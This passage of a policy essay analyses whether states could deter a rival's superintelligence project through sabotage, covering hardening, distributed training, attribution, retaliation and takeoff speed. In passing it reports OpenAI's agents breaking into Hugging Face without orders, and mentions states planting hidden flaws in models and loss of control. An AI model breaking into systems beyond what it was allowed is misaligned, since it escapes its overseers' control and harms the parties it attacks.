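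MIRI expects much less from sabotage. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, and if somebody interferes with it, they can go back to an earlier saved copy. They lose roughly the time the interference went unnoticed, plus the time needed to repair the system. A saboteur would have to stay hidden for about three months to destroy three months of progress this way.

That is a long time, but AI companies do overlook things. OpenAI took 55 days to connect its agents' first odd behaviour with the break-in at Hugging Face. Saved copies are also less useful if nobody knows when the interference began, since any of them might be corrupt. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or just claim that it had, and that the United States might not trust those models with military work. Such sabotage would leave the project running but make its product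 less useful. It would probably work better against a state in a hurry than against one with time to check or retrain its models.

Malicious software can also destroy machines. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11 percent of the vulnerable centrifuges. If an AI project lost 11 percent of its chips and nothing else, work that would have taken 11 months would take a little over 12. MIRI doubts that a similar weapon would do much better against AI, because different organisations run different kinds of hardware and could switch off the power once they noticed the attack. However, Stuxnet's makers wanted it to stay hidden, so a weapon that didn't need to stay hidden might damage a larger share.

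Missiles and drones destroy hardware more reliably, but an attacker has to reach enough of it. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That number seems fair for a whole national AI industry, but a single project uses far fewer sites. Epoch AI's public database of the largest American sites began with only 13. Hundreds of targets becomes a more realistic count if the project can move. Wildeford and Delaney expect that a state could rebuild its data centers or continue training elsewhere, so a rival might also have to attack the places where the project could go next.

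### Burying and guarding

A state that expects sabotage can prepare by building its data centers underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A gigawatt site usually takes 1 to 3.6 years to build, so by that estimate an underground one would take 3 to 18 years.

A state that started digging an underground site when recursive self-improvement was only a few months away would be far too late, but one that foresaw a slow takeoff could start years earlier. A slow takeoff therefore gives a project's owner time to protect it, as well as giving rivals time to notice it.

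Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protection would take a great deal of time and effort and make the project less competitive. Delaney likewise notes that protection might let China catch up. This is a strong reply if the race is close, since a state with a lead of a few months can hardly pause for three years to build underground. But it could keep working in ordinary buildings while it prepared a smaller underground site for the final stage, when it would most fear an attack. This would still divert money and engineers from research, and it would work only if the final stage fitted into the smaller site.

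Computer security can improve much faster than new facilities can be built. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a leading project might use so many AIs to find and fix flaws in its own software that even a determined state could hardly break in. AI could also improve surveillance of the project's staff and buildings, which would make covert sabotage by people harder. Attackers would have AI too, but if the project was ahead, their AI would be worse than the project's. So a project might become hardest to sabotage at about the time it became most dangerous, and a faster takeoff would bring that point sooner.

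Some analysts support hardening. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours greater resilience.

### Spreading the work over many sites

A state can spread training across several sites instead of protecting one, so that attackers have more sites to hit. This used to be impractical for large models because thousands of chips had to exchange results after every step, which required extremely fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their copies. This greatly reduces the data they exchange, but the copies drift apart between merges, which wastes some of the work.

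*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways to spread training across locations. In the first, a large company links its own data centers, and companies had already trained several leading models this way. In the second, many participants pool their computers over the internet without central control. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, the largest models trained the second way had used about a thousandth of the computing power of leading models such as xAI's Grok 4.

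Training over the internet has since improved. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model trained this way that has 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The computers spent 94.5 percent of their time computing rather than waiting for data.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, modelled whether a developer could evade a strict limit on unregistered computing by training across very small sites. The model therefore limits each site to the computing power of 16 H100 chips and an ordinary internet connection, and lets training last up to two years. The table shows what a developer would need to match the computing power used to train three well-known models.

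| Model to match | Number of sites | Efficiency compared with a single site | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 60% | $6 million |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 26% | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 15% | $441 million |

Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows, mainly because the developer has to merge more copies of the model that have diverged. Small sites also lack the memory for a large model, so the developer would have to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. At GPT-4's scale, these two inefficiencies together would waste more than nine-tenths of the computation.

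Even so, Rahman does not see the cost as a serious obstacle. A training run about half the size of GPT-4's would cost around three times as much if it were spread across sites with slow connections instead of run in one place, and a government could easily afford that. Time is the bigger problem, because all three models date from 2023 or 2024, and a state that spent two years matching one of them would not win a race to superintelligence.

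But a state that only wants to survive an attack does not need such tiny sites. It can use large, visible ones if it has enough of them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that even a very large training run does not need a single site. One configuration that Rahman cites would connect 23 large data centers with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and draw 10 gigawatts. If the work were spread evenly and could move freely between sites, destroying three of the 23 would leave 87 percent of the computing power, and a job that would have taken 11 months would take less than 13. A rival would have to destroy 12 to cut the project's speed by more than half.

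Work does not always move freely, because in ordinary training the failure of one part can stall the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a way to avoid this by dividing the chips into units that train independently, so the others continue when one fails. The team simulated a system of 2.4 million chips, each of which broke down about once a year. The system did useful work 40 percent of the time with all the chips in one unit and 86 percent of the time with 16 units.

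Google's simulation shows that a developer can design a training run to survive the sudden loss of a part. It doesn't show how many sites a project could lose in a war, because the researchers were planning for breakdowns, which are random and repairable, whereas an attacker would choose its targets and try to destroy them permanently.

A recursion would probably be easier to spread out than the training of one giant model. Rahman notes that the first and largest stage of training needs the most communication, and later stages adapt more easily to scattered hardware. Thousands of AI researchers should be easier still to spread out, since they can work in different buildings and exchange only their findings. But dispersal makes secrecy harder, because each new site needs staff and connections to the others, which gives spies more places to try.

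### What survives an attack

If a project loses its data centers, its developers can still have copies of the model elsewhere, and its researchers still know how they built it. But they would have to replace the hardware. A government could take over chips that other companies were using, and it might do so quickly in an emergency. Rebuilding a gigawatt site would take at least a year at the usual pace.

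A blockade of the chip supply could make the delay much longer. It probably comes closer to denial than any other method short of nuclear war, since a state that had lost its chips and could not buy more would have few ways to recover. But it would also hurt commercial AI services, which MAIM is supposed to leave alone, and it would have little effect in a short window on a project that already had the chips it needed.

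*Against racing to AGI* doubts that sabotage could hold AI back permanently. Better algorithms and chips let developers do more with less hardware every year, and threats to large data centers don't stop those improvements. Eventually a state could pass the old frontier without a large data center. The argument is persuasive over a decade or more, but MAIM is meant to be temporary, and whether it could last long enough depends on how quickly the hardware requirement falls.

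Because knowledge is easy to copy, rivals can also steal it. In the comments on Wildeford's essay, the defender of MAIM says that stealing a model is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft works even against a project that a rival cannot destroy, but it narrows the gap only if the thief has enough chips to use what it has stolen. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete even with the same models. Theft also spreads dangerous AI to a second state and does not reduce the risk of losing control.

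### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

In early March 2026, during the war in Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud data centers. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), Amazon said that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a third site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

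Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that the sites went offline and the outages affected banking and payments. Amazon at first expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections fully (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026), and it warned that recovery would be prolonged. But the effects stayed in the region. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) contrasted this "localized and limited disruption" with earlier Amazon software failures, which caused outages worldwide.

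Cloud companies prepare for accidents by dividing each region into zones, separate data centers that can take over from one another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so the standard backup plans failed. Those plans are meant for a fire or power cut that affects one site at a time, but an enemy can hit several together.

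The strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that ordinary data centers are easy to damage, and they show that a state at war will attack them. They are weaker evidence that sabotage can stop an AI project. The sites were serving banks and other customers, and they were in small countries within reach of Iranian drones and far from the American mainland. A company training a model entirely at the two Emirati sites would have had to stop, but one that had spread the training over several continents could have continued with a little less computing power.

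### Evidence from strategy games

Nobody has yet tried to stop a bid for superintelligence, so strategy games are the closest thing to a test. In one, Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies competing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes what the three lead facilitators learned from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

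They found that disruptions to the chip supply created mistrust and slowed AI progress but did not stop it. In a typical case, China blockaded Taiwan, which slowed the American teams' research and provoked an American response. In quite a few games, the side losing the technological race attacked the leader near the end, so the prospect of an attack had evidently not deterred the leader.

Cyberattacks were often decisive late in a game, mainly because they let one side steal the other's research. Occasionally a team gained so much cyber power that the game ended before anyone had built the AI. Open warfare reduced the number of working data centers, but it also gave teams a strong reason to rush to deploy their AI.

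The results of these games match those of the tabletop exercises in MIRI's essay, where even physical strikes had not halted AI development, but both accounts are informal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied on what three people remembered and judged important, and they do not report how often each kind of attack succeeded. The rules also influence the results. In Intelligence Rising, a blockade reduces a team's research capacity, and dice settle many conflicts. If the designers had let a successful strike end a project, players might have seen sabotage stop AI development quite often.

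### When only missiles remain

Good computer security and careful guards can defeat covert sabotage, but they do not stop a missile. *Against racing to AGI* raises the concern that hardening could leave missiles as the only threat. The escalation ladder would then lose its lower steps, so a government could no longer give a mild warning first.

This could happen well before AI projects are secure against everyone. A state with weak cyber forces might run out of covert options while stronger states still had some. Even a state with strong cyber forces might manage to break into a project but not to do enough damage. *Against racing to AGI* notes that states have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks even during wars, which is some reason to expect this.

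The paper describes a scenario in which a rival has begun to hide its work, and a government wrongly believes that the rival is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data center. To uphold deterrence, the government considers firing missiles at the site, which would risk a nuclear war. Hiding and hardening are especially dangerous together, because hardening leaves missiles as the government's only option and hiding makes it less likely to aim them at the right place. Dispersal would increase the danger further, because to disable a project with 23 sites, a government might have to fire at a dozen or more of them at once, which the other side could easily mistake for the start of a general war.

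A government in this position might also decide not to fire. Hardening would then end MAIM without a war, and the rival could continue towards superintelligence undisturbed.

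## Attribution, retaliation and the will to act

A government that can still disable a rival's project must also be willing to do so, and its willingness depends partly on whether the victim will find out who did it. Attribution means establishing who was responsible for an act with enough confidence to respond. Wildeford and Delaney list weak attribution as one of MAIM's faults. A nuclear attack would leave little doubt about its origin, but an attacker with advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication habits. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can deter without attribution.

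The two sides are partly arguing about different attribution problems. A victim may be unable to tell sabotage from an ordinary failure, or it may know that somebody attacked it but not who. It can also be unclear which state or company is behind a dangerous AI project, or behind an attack that AI carried out. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply covers only the problem of identifying the saboteur.

### Sabotage or bad luck

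Training is unpredictable, which can hide sabotage but also keeps the victim from learning that anyone is threatening it. Suppose a company's training runs fail for ordinary reasons 20 percent of the time, and sabotage would raise this to 80 percent. The company initially sees a 10 percent chance that a rival is interfering. One failed run should raise its estimate to 31 percent, two in a row to 64 percent and three to 88 percent. If each run takes two months, the company needs half a year of failures to become fairly sure. These figures are invented, and they may understate the delay, because a single stubborn bug could also cause three failures in a row.

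Sabotage can achieve denial even if the company never learns why its training run failed. But a company that blames bad luck will start again, and other companies will not learn that they might be attacked too. Repeated failures might convince developers that a method does not work, which would discourage them without any threat, but they would probably then look for a better method. Secret sabotage can therefore delay one project without discouraging the next. A government may then have to attack each project in turn, which deterrence is supposed to make unnecessary.

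### Who did it

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger when the victim knows that somebody attacked it. A state that expects one of its rivals to wreck its project has a reason not to start, even if it would never learn which rival did it.

Deterrence also requires the target state to know whose limit it has crossed. Suppose Russia would sabotage an American company once it reached 70 percent automation, and China only at 90 percent. If Russia attacks at 75 percent and Washington blames China, American officials will conclude that China attacks companies that stay within its limits, and will have less reason to respect those limits.

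Anonymity also undermines the early warning attacks that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. Unlike denial, these warnings depend on attribution, because the victim has to know who is uncomfortable and about what.

No state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, as Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In general, the easier an attack is to trace, the better it works as a warning and the more likely it is to bring retaliation.

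| Kind of sabotage | What the victim knows | Value as a warning | Risk of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden fault that looks like a bug | Probably nothing | None | Very low |
| An obvious cyberattack that nobody admits | That somebody attacked it | Weak | Moderate, and possibly against the wrong state |
| A cyberattack that the saboteur admits in private | Who attacked it and why | Strong | Higher, but leaders can let it pass quietly |
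| A missile strike | Who attacked it | Strong | Highest |

A private admission looks like the best compromise, although it gives the victim proof that it could later use to justify retaliation.

Publicly naming a culprit does not settle who was responsible. In August 2026, the US Justice Department and the FBI announced the seizure of internet domains used by two hacking platforms, which they said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used to target American infrastructure. The next day, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that the statement lacked evidence (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). American officials were evidently sure enough to seize some domains, but they would presumably want to be much surer, and to have allies who agreed with them, before doing anything that risked a war.

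### Who is behind an AI project or an AI attack

The saboteur also has an attribution problem, because sabotage works only if it hits the right project. The saboteur has to find out which company is using a suspicious data center and whether a government is directing the work. If the government isn't involved, threatening it achieves little unless it is willing to rein in the company. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by an American company. They would then have less reason to fear American dominance but more reason to fear an accident.

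An AI-run attack may have no obvious culprit. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a state should punish when an autonomous swarm with no clear operator attacks it. Something close to this happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without orders from anyone at OpenAI. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government could easily have mistaken the attack for American sabotage.

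Another case from 2026 involved human operators. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic report on a Chinese-speaking group that used the company's model Claude to hunt for software flaws largely autonomously. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. A victim of such a group might suspect the Chinese state because the work was skilled and done by Chinese speakers, when the culprits could be students with a good AI model. Anthropic could investigate because the group used its service. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, no AI company would have had the records.

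### Threats that have to stay secret

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state's readiness to maim rival projects "must be common knowledge". This is hard to combine with covert sabotage, which relies on flaws the rival has not found.

Suppose a state has secret access to a rival's laboratory and an 80 percent chance of stopping its project. The rival would give up if it believed the chance was above 50 percent, but without evidence it puts the chance at 30 percent and carries on. If the state proves its access, the rival fixes the security flaw that allowed it, and the real chance falls to 20 percent. The state can probably stop the project by keeping its access secret, but it can't use that access to deter the rival. Nuclear weapons are different, because a rival that has watched a nuclear test still can't stop the missiles.

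A state with several ways into a laboratory could reduce this problem by revealing one and letting the rival worry about the rest. It could also rely on its reputation. In the same statement of August 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry accused the US National Security Agency of preparing the means to disrupt China's National Time Service Center, with large-scale destructive attacks in mind. If Beijing believes its own accusation, it fears American cyberweapons that Washington has not announced. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a threat can arise without a formal declaration.

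But a government can fear hackers in general without knowing which of its AI projects is at risk or what it should stop doing. Public threats are also awkward for governments that deny having the means to carry them out. According to Martin, Beijing routinely denies conducting offensive cyber operations, so it can hardly threaten openly to use them against an AI company.

Missile strikes and blockades of chip supplies make better threats than secret flaws because their effects are well known. A state that needs rivals to see its threat will therefore tend towards the most provocative kinds of sabotage, which are also the kinds it has most reason to fear carrying out.

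### Deterring the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney consider this fear the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility, since the target can threaten to retaliate. They say that under its 2018 nuclear policy, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and they suggest that China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

The wording of that policy is less definite. Under the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as those on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces or their command systems. The passage does not mention cyberattacks, and it deliberately leaves some ambiguity about what would bring a nuclear response. According to Defense News'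 *Yes a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018), two of the review's main authors told reporters that it gave more examples but did not change when a president might order a nuclear response.

A cyberattack that blacked out American cities might well qualify as an extreme circumstance. A corrupted training run almost certainly would not, and a nuclear threat over one would be hard to believe. Destroying several large data centers falls between the two, and a Chinese planner could not safely assume that the United States would hold back.

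The danger of retaliation also depends on attribution. A state that wants to prevent a rival's dominance gains from sabotage if

reduction in the chance of dominance × harm from dominance > chance of being identified × chance of retaliation × harm from retaliation.

Suppose a state would suffer 100 units of harm from a rival's dominance and 200 from a war, and that a victim who identifies the saboteur goes to war half the time. A covert attack cuts the chance of dominance by 30 percentage points and has a 20 percent chance of being traced to the state. It prevents 30 units of expected harm and adds 20, so the state attacks. A missile strike cuts the chance of dominance by 80 points, but the victim is certain to identify the attacker. It prevents 80 units of expected harm and adds 100, so the state holds back.

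Weak attribution makes covert sabotage easier to carry out, although Wildeford and Delaney count it against MAIM. Their warning about nuclear retaliation applies mainly to open attacks.

Mueller looks at the problem from the side of a state that wants to protect its AI projects. He sorts its options into three approaches:

- **Protect and preempt.** The state makes an attack look likely to fail, by defending, hiding, hardening or duplicating its facilities. It pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. It might also strike first at the rival's means of attack, at the risk of starting a war.
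- **Threaten and respond.** The state threatens to make an attack too costly. The United States already has the armed forces for this, so the threat may cost less than protecting everything.
- **Reassure and reward.** The state makes leaving its projects alone more attractive, for example by sharing technology or by giving rivals a view of its work.

Covert attacks weaken the threat of punishment because an attacker that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. Mueller cites Martin Libicki's *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009) on this familiar problem in cyber deterrence. However, attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage, which would make them less tempting.

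Retaliating in kind may not work either. A state that is losing the AI race might gladly accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for damage to the leader's more valuable one. The leader would have to threaten something the follower valued more, and the follower might doubt that the leader would carry out such a threat.

Mueller considers better attribution of covert attacks plainly desirable, but its effect on MAIM would be mixed. It would help victims understand warnings but make rivals more reluctant to send them. In the example above, raising the chance of identifying a covert saboteur from 20 to 40 percent raises the expected cost from 20 to 40, and the state no longer attacks.

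### What governments would have to believe

A government will accept such risks only if it thinks the alternative is worse. Wildeford and Delaney argue that it would have to be confident enough that a rival was about to dominate it to risk a war. They think this is unlikely, because governments currently see AI training as a normal activity and missile attacks on data centers as outrageous.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change. They write that many American security analysts already understand the stakes and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. They also point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930. But governments accepted it after they had seen what nuclear weapons could do, whereas MAIM requires them to be convinced before anyone has built a superintelligence.

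Chinese leaders might also reasonably conclude that they have little to fear. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would give a state neither a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces nor a perfect defence against them. If he is right, even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first, copy the results through espionage and put them to better use.

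Mueller thinks stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. He therefore advises the frontrunner in the race not to exaggerate AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only if rivals are frightened enough to attack. Calming them would reduce both the danger of sabotage and its deterrent effect.

### Official statements in 2026

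In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the security risks of AI. He described AI as a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers (translated in Cowhig 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Martin reported that Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

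This is a clear statement by China's top intelligence official that American AI threatens Chinese security, but it is far from a threat of sabotage. Chen was concerned about what AI could already do for hackers, spies and political opponents, and the first risk he listed was to China's own political system. He called for a domestic system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also complained about American export controls and closed models, so he wanted China to have better access to the technology rather than for the United States to stop developing it. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that China was itself unwilling to slow down.

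Chinese concerns seem to be moving closer to those that MAIM assumes. Policymakers in Beijing had concentrated on immediate harms such as deepfakes until the hacking ability of the best models drew their attention to national security, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*. The day after Chen's essay appeared, China's internet regulator released a new AI governance framework that treats loss of control as a core risk. But the framework is guidance, and a government can worry about losing control of AI without believing that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage.

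American complaints that month were mostly about copying. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious" distillation on an industrial scale, which means training a model on another model's answers. The accusation treats China as a follower that takes American work, and MAIM is not meant to stop followers.

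The closest thing to a threat came from outside government. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on AGI and great-power rivalry. Stokes, a former Obama administration official, called for exercises to prepare the United States to respond to China's AI development, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. At an event in September, he included strikes on Chinese data centers among the options to study, but admitted that they could lead to all-out war.

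Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, replied the next day. According to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, Hu wrote that China should treat such strikes as a declaration of war and retaliate against targets including the American mainland. He said that his aim was to prevent a war by making the consequences of an attack clear. Neither man spoke for a government, but their exchange is a small example of counter-deterrence, since Hu answered the suggestion of an open attack with a threat of retaliation.

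Governments may say more to each other in private. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI safeguards in May 2026, and by early September their officials were preparing a first formal dialogue on AI safety. Such talks would be a natural place to warn about automated research. The public statements, however, name no development in AI that would trigger sabotage and promise no response to one, so they would not deter a company deciding whether to begin a recursion.

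## Whether a slow takeoff still needs the threat

Governments may have named no trigger because they do not expect any one AI project to defeat them, and Mazarr thinks they are largely right. In his 2026 essay he argues that superintelligence will arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", so no single moment will let one state dominate the others. Without such a moment, an attack would not be worth the risk of war. Unlike most objections to MAIM, which concern a takeoff too fast for sabotage, Mazarr's is that a slow takeoff would make sabotage unnecessary.

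### Uneven progress

Mazarr expects AI to advance much faster in some fields than in others. He argues that even a hugely intelligent AI would not bring proportionate gains in biology, scientific discovery and strategy, because so many causes interact in these fields and chance plays so large a part. Where AI helps a great deal, people still have to test its discoveries and manufacture its inventions, which will often take years. Developers will probably also need new kinds of AI model to reach superintelligence, and Mazarr thinks this variety of models will make progress even more uneven.

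Uneven progress across fields would not reassure a rival if AI research were one of the fields where AI improved quickly. It may well be one, since researchers do most of that work on computers and can measure many of the results. An AI that was mediocre at biology and diplomacy but superb at designing its successor could still begin recursive self-improvement.

Mazarr finds little sign that either government currently expects sudden defeat. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there. Most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly calls the competition a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to AGI.

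### Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives detailed reasons to doubt that AGI could make a first strike or a missile defence reliable enough to overcome nuclear deterrence.

To succeed, a first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons and the attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. There is then an 87 percent chance that at least one survives. Even at 99.9 percent per weapon, that chance is 18 percent. The rival can also add decoys. Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that combining data from so many sensors may be more than any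 computer could manage.

A cyberattack on the rival's command system might disable all the weapons at once, but Fearon argues that governments can isolate these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and protect the remaining radio links with encryption and printed code tables. The damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to attack physically or overthrow the government. Delaney considers using miniature drones to block missile launchers, but expects that dozens of warheads could remain usable.

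Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve. The retaliating state could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. It seems to have done so partly because of American missile defences and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had limited such defences.

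Fearon uses North Korea as an example of how much protection nuclear weapons give. Its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet the country is quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, explosive economic growth from AGI would not allow the United States to conquer China.

This is a strong argument against the fear of conquest, but it depends partly on the threatened state having time to adapt. Many of Fearon's replies describe what the state could do next, such as isolating its command system or finding new ways to deliver its weapons. In a slow takeoff it could probably keep up with new threats, but in a fast one its existing forces would have to be enough. Nuclear deterrence is therefore most likely to survive in a slow takeoff, which is the kind Mazarr expects.

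Fearon also accepts that AGI could cause serious losses short of conquest. It could help a state seize territory that a nuclear-armed rival does not consider vital, or help China disable American forces early in a war over Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of advantage "subnuclear dominance" and distinguish it from a "strategic monopoly". Fearon takes no position on the danger of losing control of AI. Nuclear deterrence would do little to reduce that danger, because an AI that had escaped its makers might have no cities to threaten.

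### Turning capability into power

Jacob Stokes argues more broadly in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that building AGI would not automatically let a state dominate its rivals, because the state would first have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. The AI would have to do valuable tasks cost-effectively compared with the alternatives, which Stokes thinks could sometimes be unworkable.

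Fearon imagines an AI that devises a brilliant way to use drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to learn to use the weapon, which takes thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, assumes that AGI will need more than a few years to spread through major economies and militaries. Rivals could use those years to copy the technology or prepare defences, even if it were too late to sabotage the original project.

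But some routes to power are faster. Stokes's list of ways AGI could shift the balance of power includes control over the world's information, which needs few new factories, and large-scale loss of control, which would not require the state to apply its AI successfully.

Slow progress might also end in dominance. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes simulations in which the technology sometimes spreads and the follower catches up with the leader. In other simulations, even a modest lead grows into extreme economic dominance, because the leader's products generate data that improve them or because its profits pay for infrastructure that the follower can't match. Neither process requires AI to improve itself. The follower gains far more by acting while the gap is small.

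That advice is hard to combine with MAIM, because a small gap between two commercial industries does little to justify sabotage. And if Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed follower would remain safe from invasion even after the gap became enormous. The prospect of a rival's economic dominance might justify subsidies, copying or a trade war, but hardly missile strikes on data centers.

### The middle range

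These arguments support Delaney's point that a takeoff can be too slow for MAIM as well as too fast. If so, MAIM suits only takeoffs fast enough to give one state a decisive advantage but slow enough for rivals to detect in time to respond.

A simple model gives an idea of how wide this range might be. A lead in time is worth more when research goes faster, so the same lead gives a larger advantage in a shorter takeoff. If research goes at a steady pace and rivals notice the takeoff as it begins, they have both the time and a reason to act only if

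response time < length of takeoff < lead in time × (progress during takeoff ÷ gap needed for dominance).

Suppose takeoff packs 20 years of ordinary progress into a much shorter time, and that a state needs to be five years of ordinary progress ahead to dominate its rivals. Suppose also that the leader is four months ahead, which is roughly one estimate of how far China currently trails the United States, and that rivals need five months to respond, as in the earlier illustration. MAIM then fits takeoffs lasting 5 to 16 months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

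| Assumption | Shortest takeoff rivals can answer | Longest takeoff that gives dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 months | 16 months |
| Rivals respond in 2 months | 2 months | 16 months |
| The leader is 8 months ahead | 5 months | 32 months |
| The leader is 1 month ahead | 5 months | 4 months, so no range remains |
| Dominance takes a gap of 10 years | 5 months | 8 months |

All of these figures except the four-month lead are guesses, and the gap needed for dominance is the hardest to estimate. *AI 2027* puts nine months between automated coding and superintelligence. That falls inside the range if dominance takes a five-year gap, but outside it if dominance takes a ten-year gap. If Fearon is right that no gap is large enough to overcome a nuclear deterrent, the range disappears for conflicts between nuclear powers, at least as far as fear of conquest is concerned.

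Rivals can extend the range to faster takeoffs by preparing their response or drawing the red line earlier. The leader extends it to slower takeoffs by getting further ahead, so American export controls that hold China back could also give China more incentive for sabotage. Espionage reduces that incentive. Delaney suggests that if China can still steal American models well into a recursion, it may never fall far enough behind to need an attack.

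The upper limit is less strict for covert sabotage, which is a smaller undertaking than war and can be worthwhile when less is at stake. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a simple game, without any AI "wonder weapons", in which the United States and China would grow the most if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. In a game like this, each state does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so neither can avoid an attack by holding back. A slow takeoff might therefore involve plenty of sabotage without any deterrence.

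### A gradual start with a fast ending

The model's weakest assumption is that progress is steady. If the same 20 years of progress were spread evenly over a 24-month takeoff, research would go ten times faster than normal. A four-month lead would then equal a little over three years of ordinary progress, which is too little for dominance.

Now suppose that the first ten years of progress take 20 months and the next ten take four. During the first 20 months, the leader is just two years ahead by this measure, and Mazarr's description of a gradual contest fits well. Over the last four months, the gap grows to ten years. Rivals who had seen no reason to attack would now have one, but their response would take five months.

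Acceleration is a good reply to Mazarr but only a partial defence of MAIM. The same takeoff can be too slow to justify sabotage for most of its length and then too fast for sabotage to work. Rivals could still stop the project if they used the slow period to prepare and agree on a red line before the takeoff accelerated, but they would have to do so while most of the evidence suggested that they had little to fear.

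Mazarr accepts that everything could change if a single, profound threshold appeared. He expects leaders to see that progress is gradual, and to stay calm because attacks would be so impractical and risky. In the example above, though, leaders could not tell from 20 months of gradual progress what the next four months would bring.

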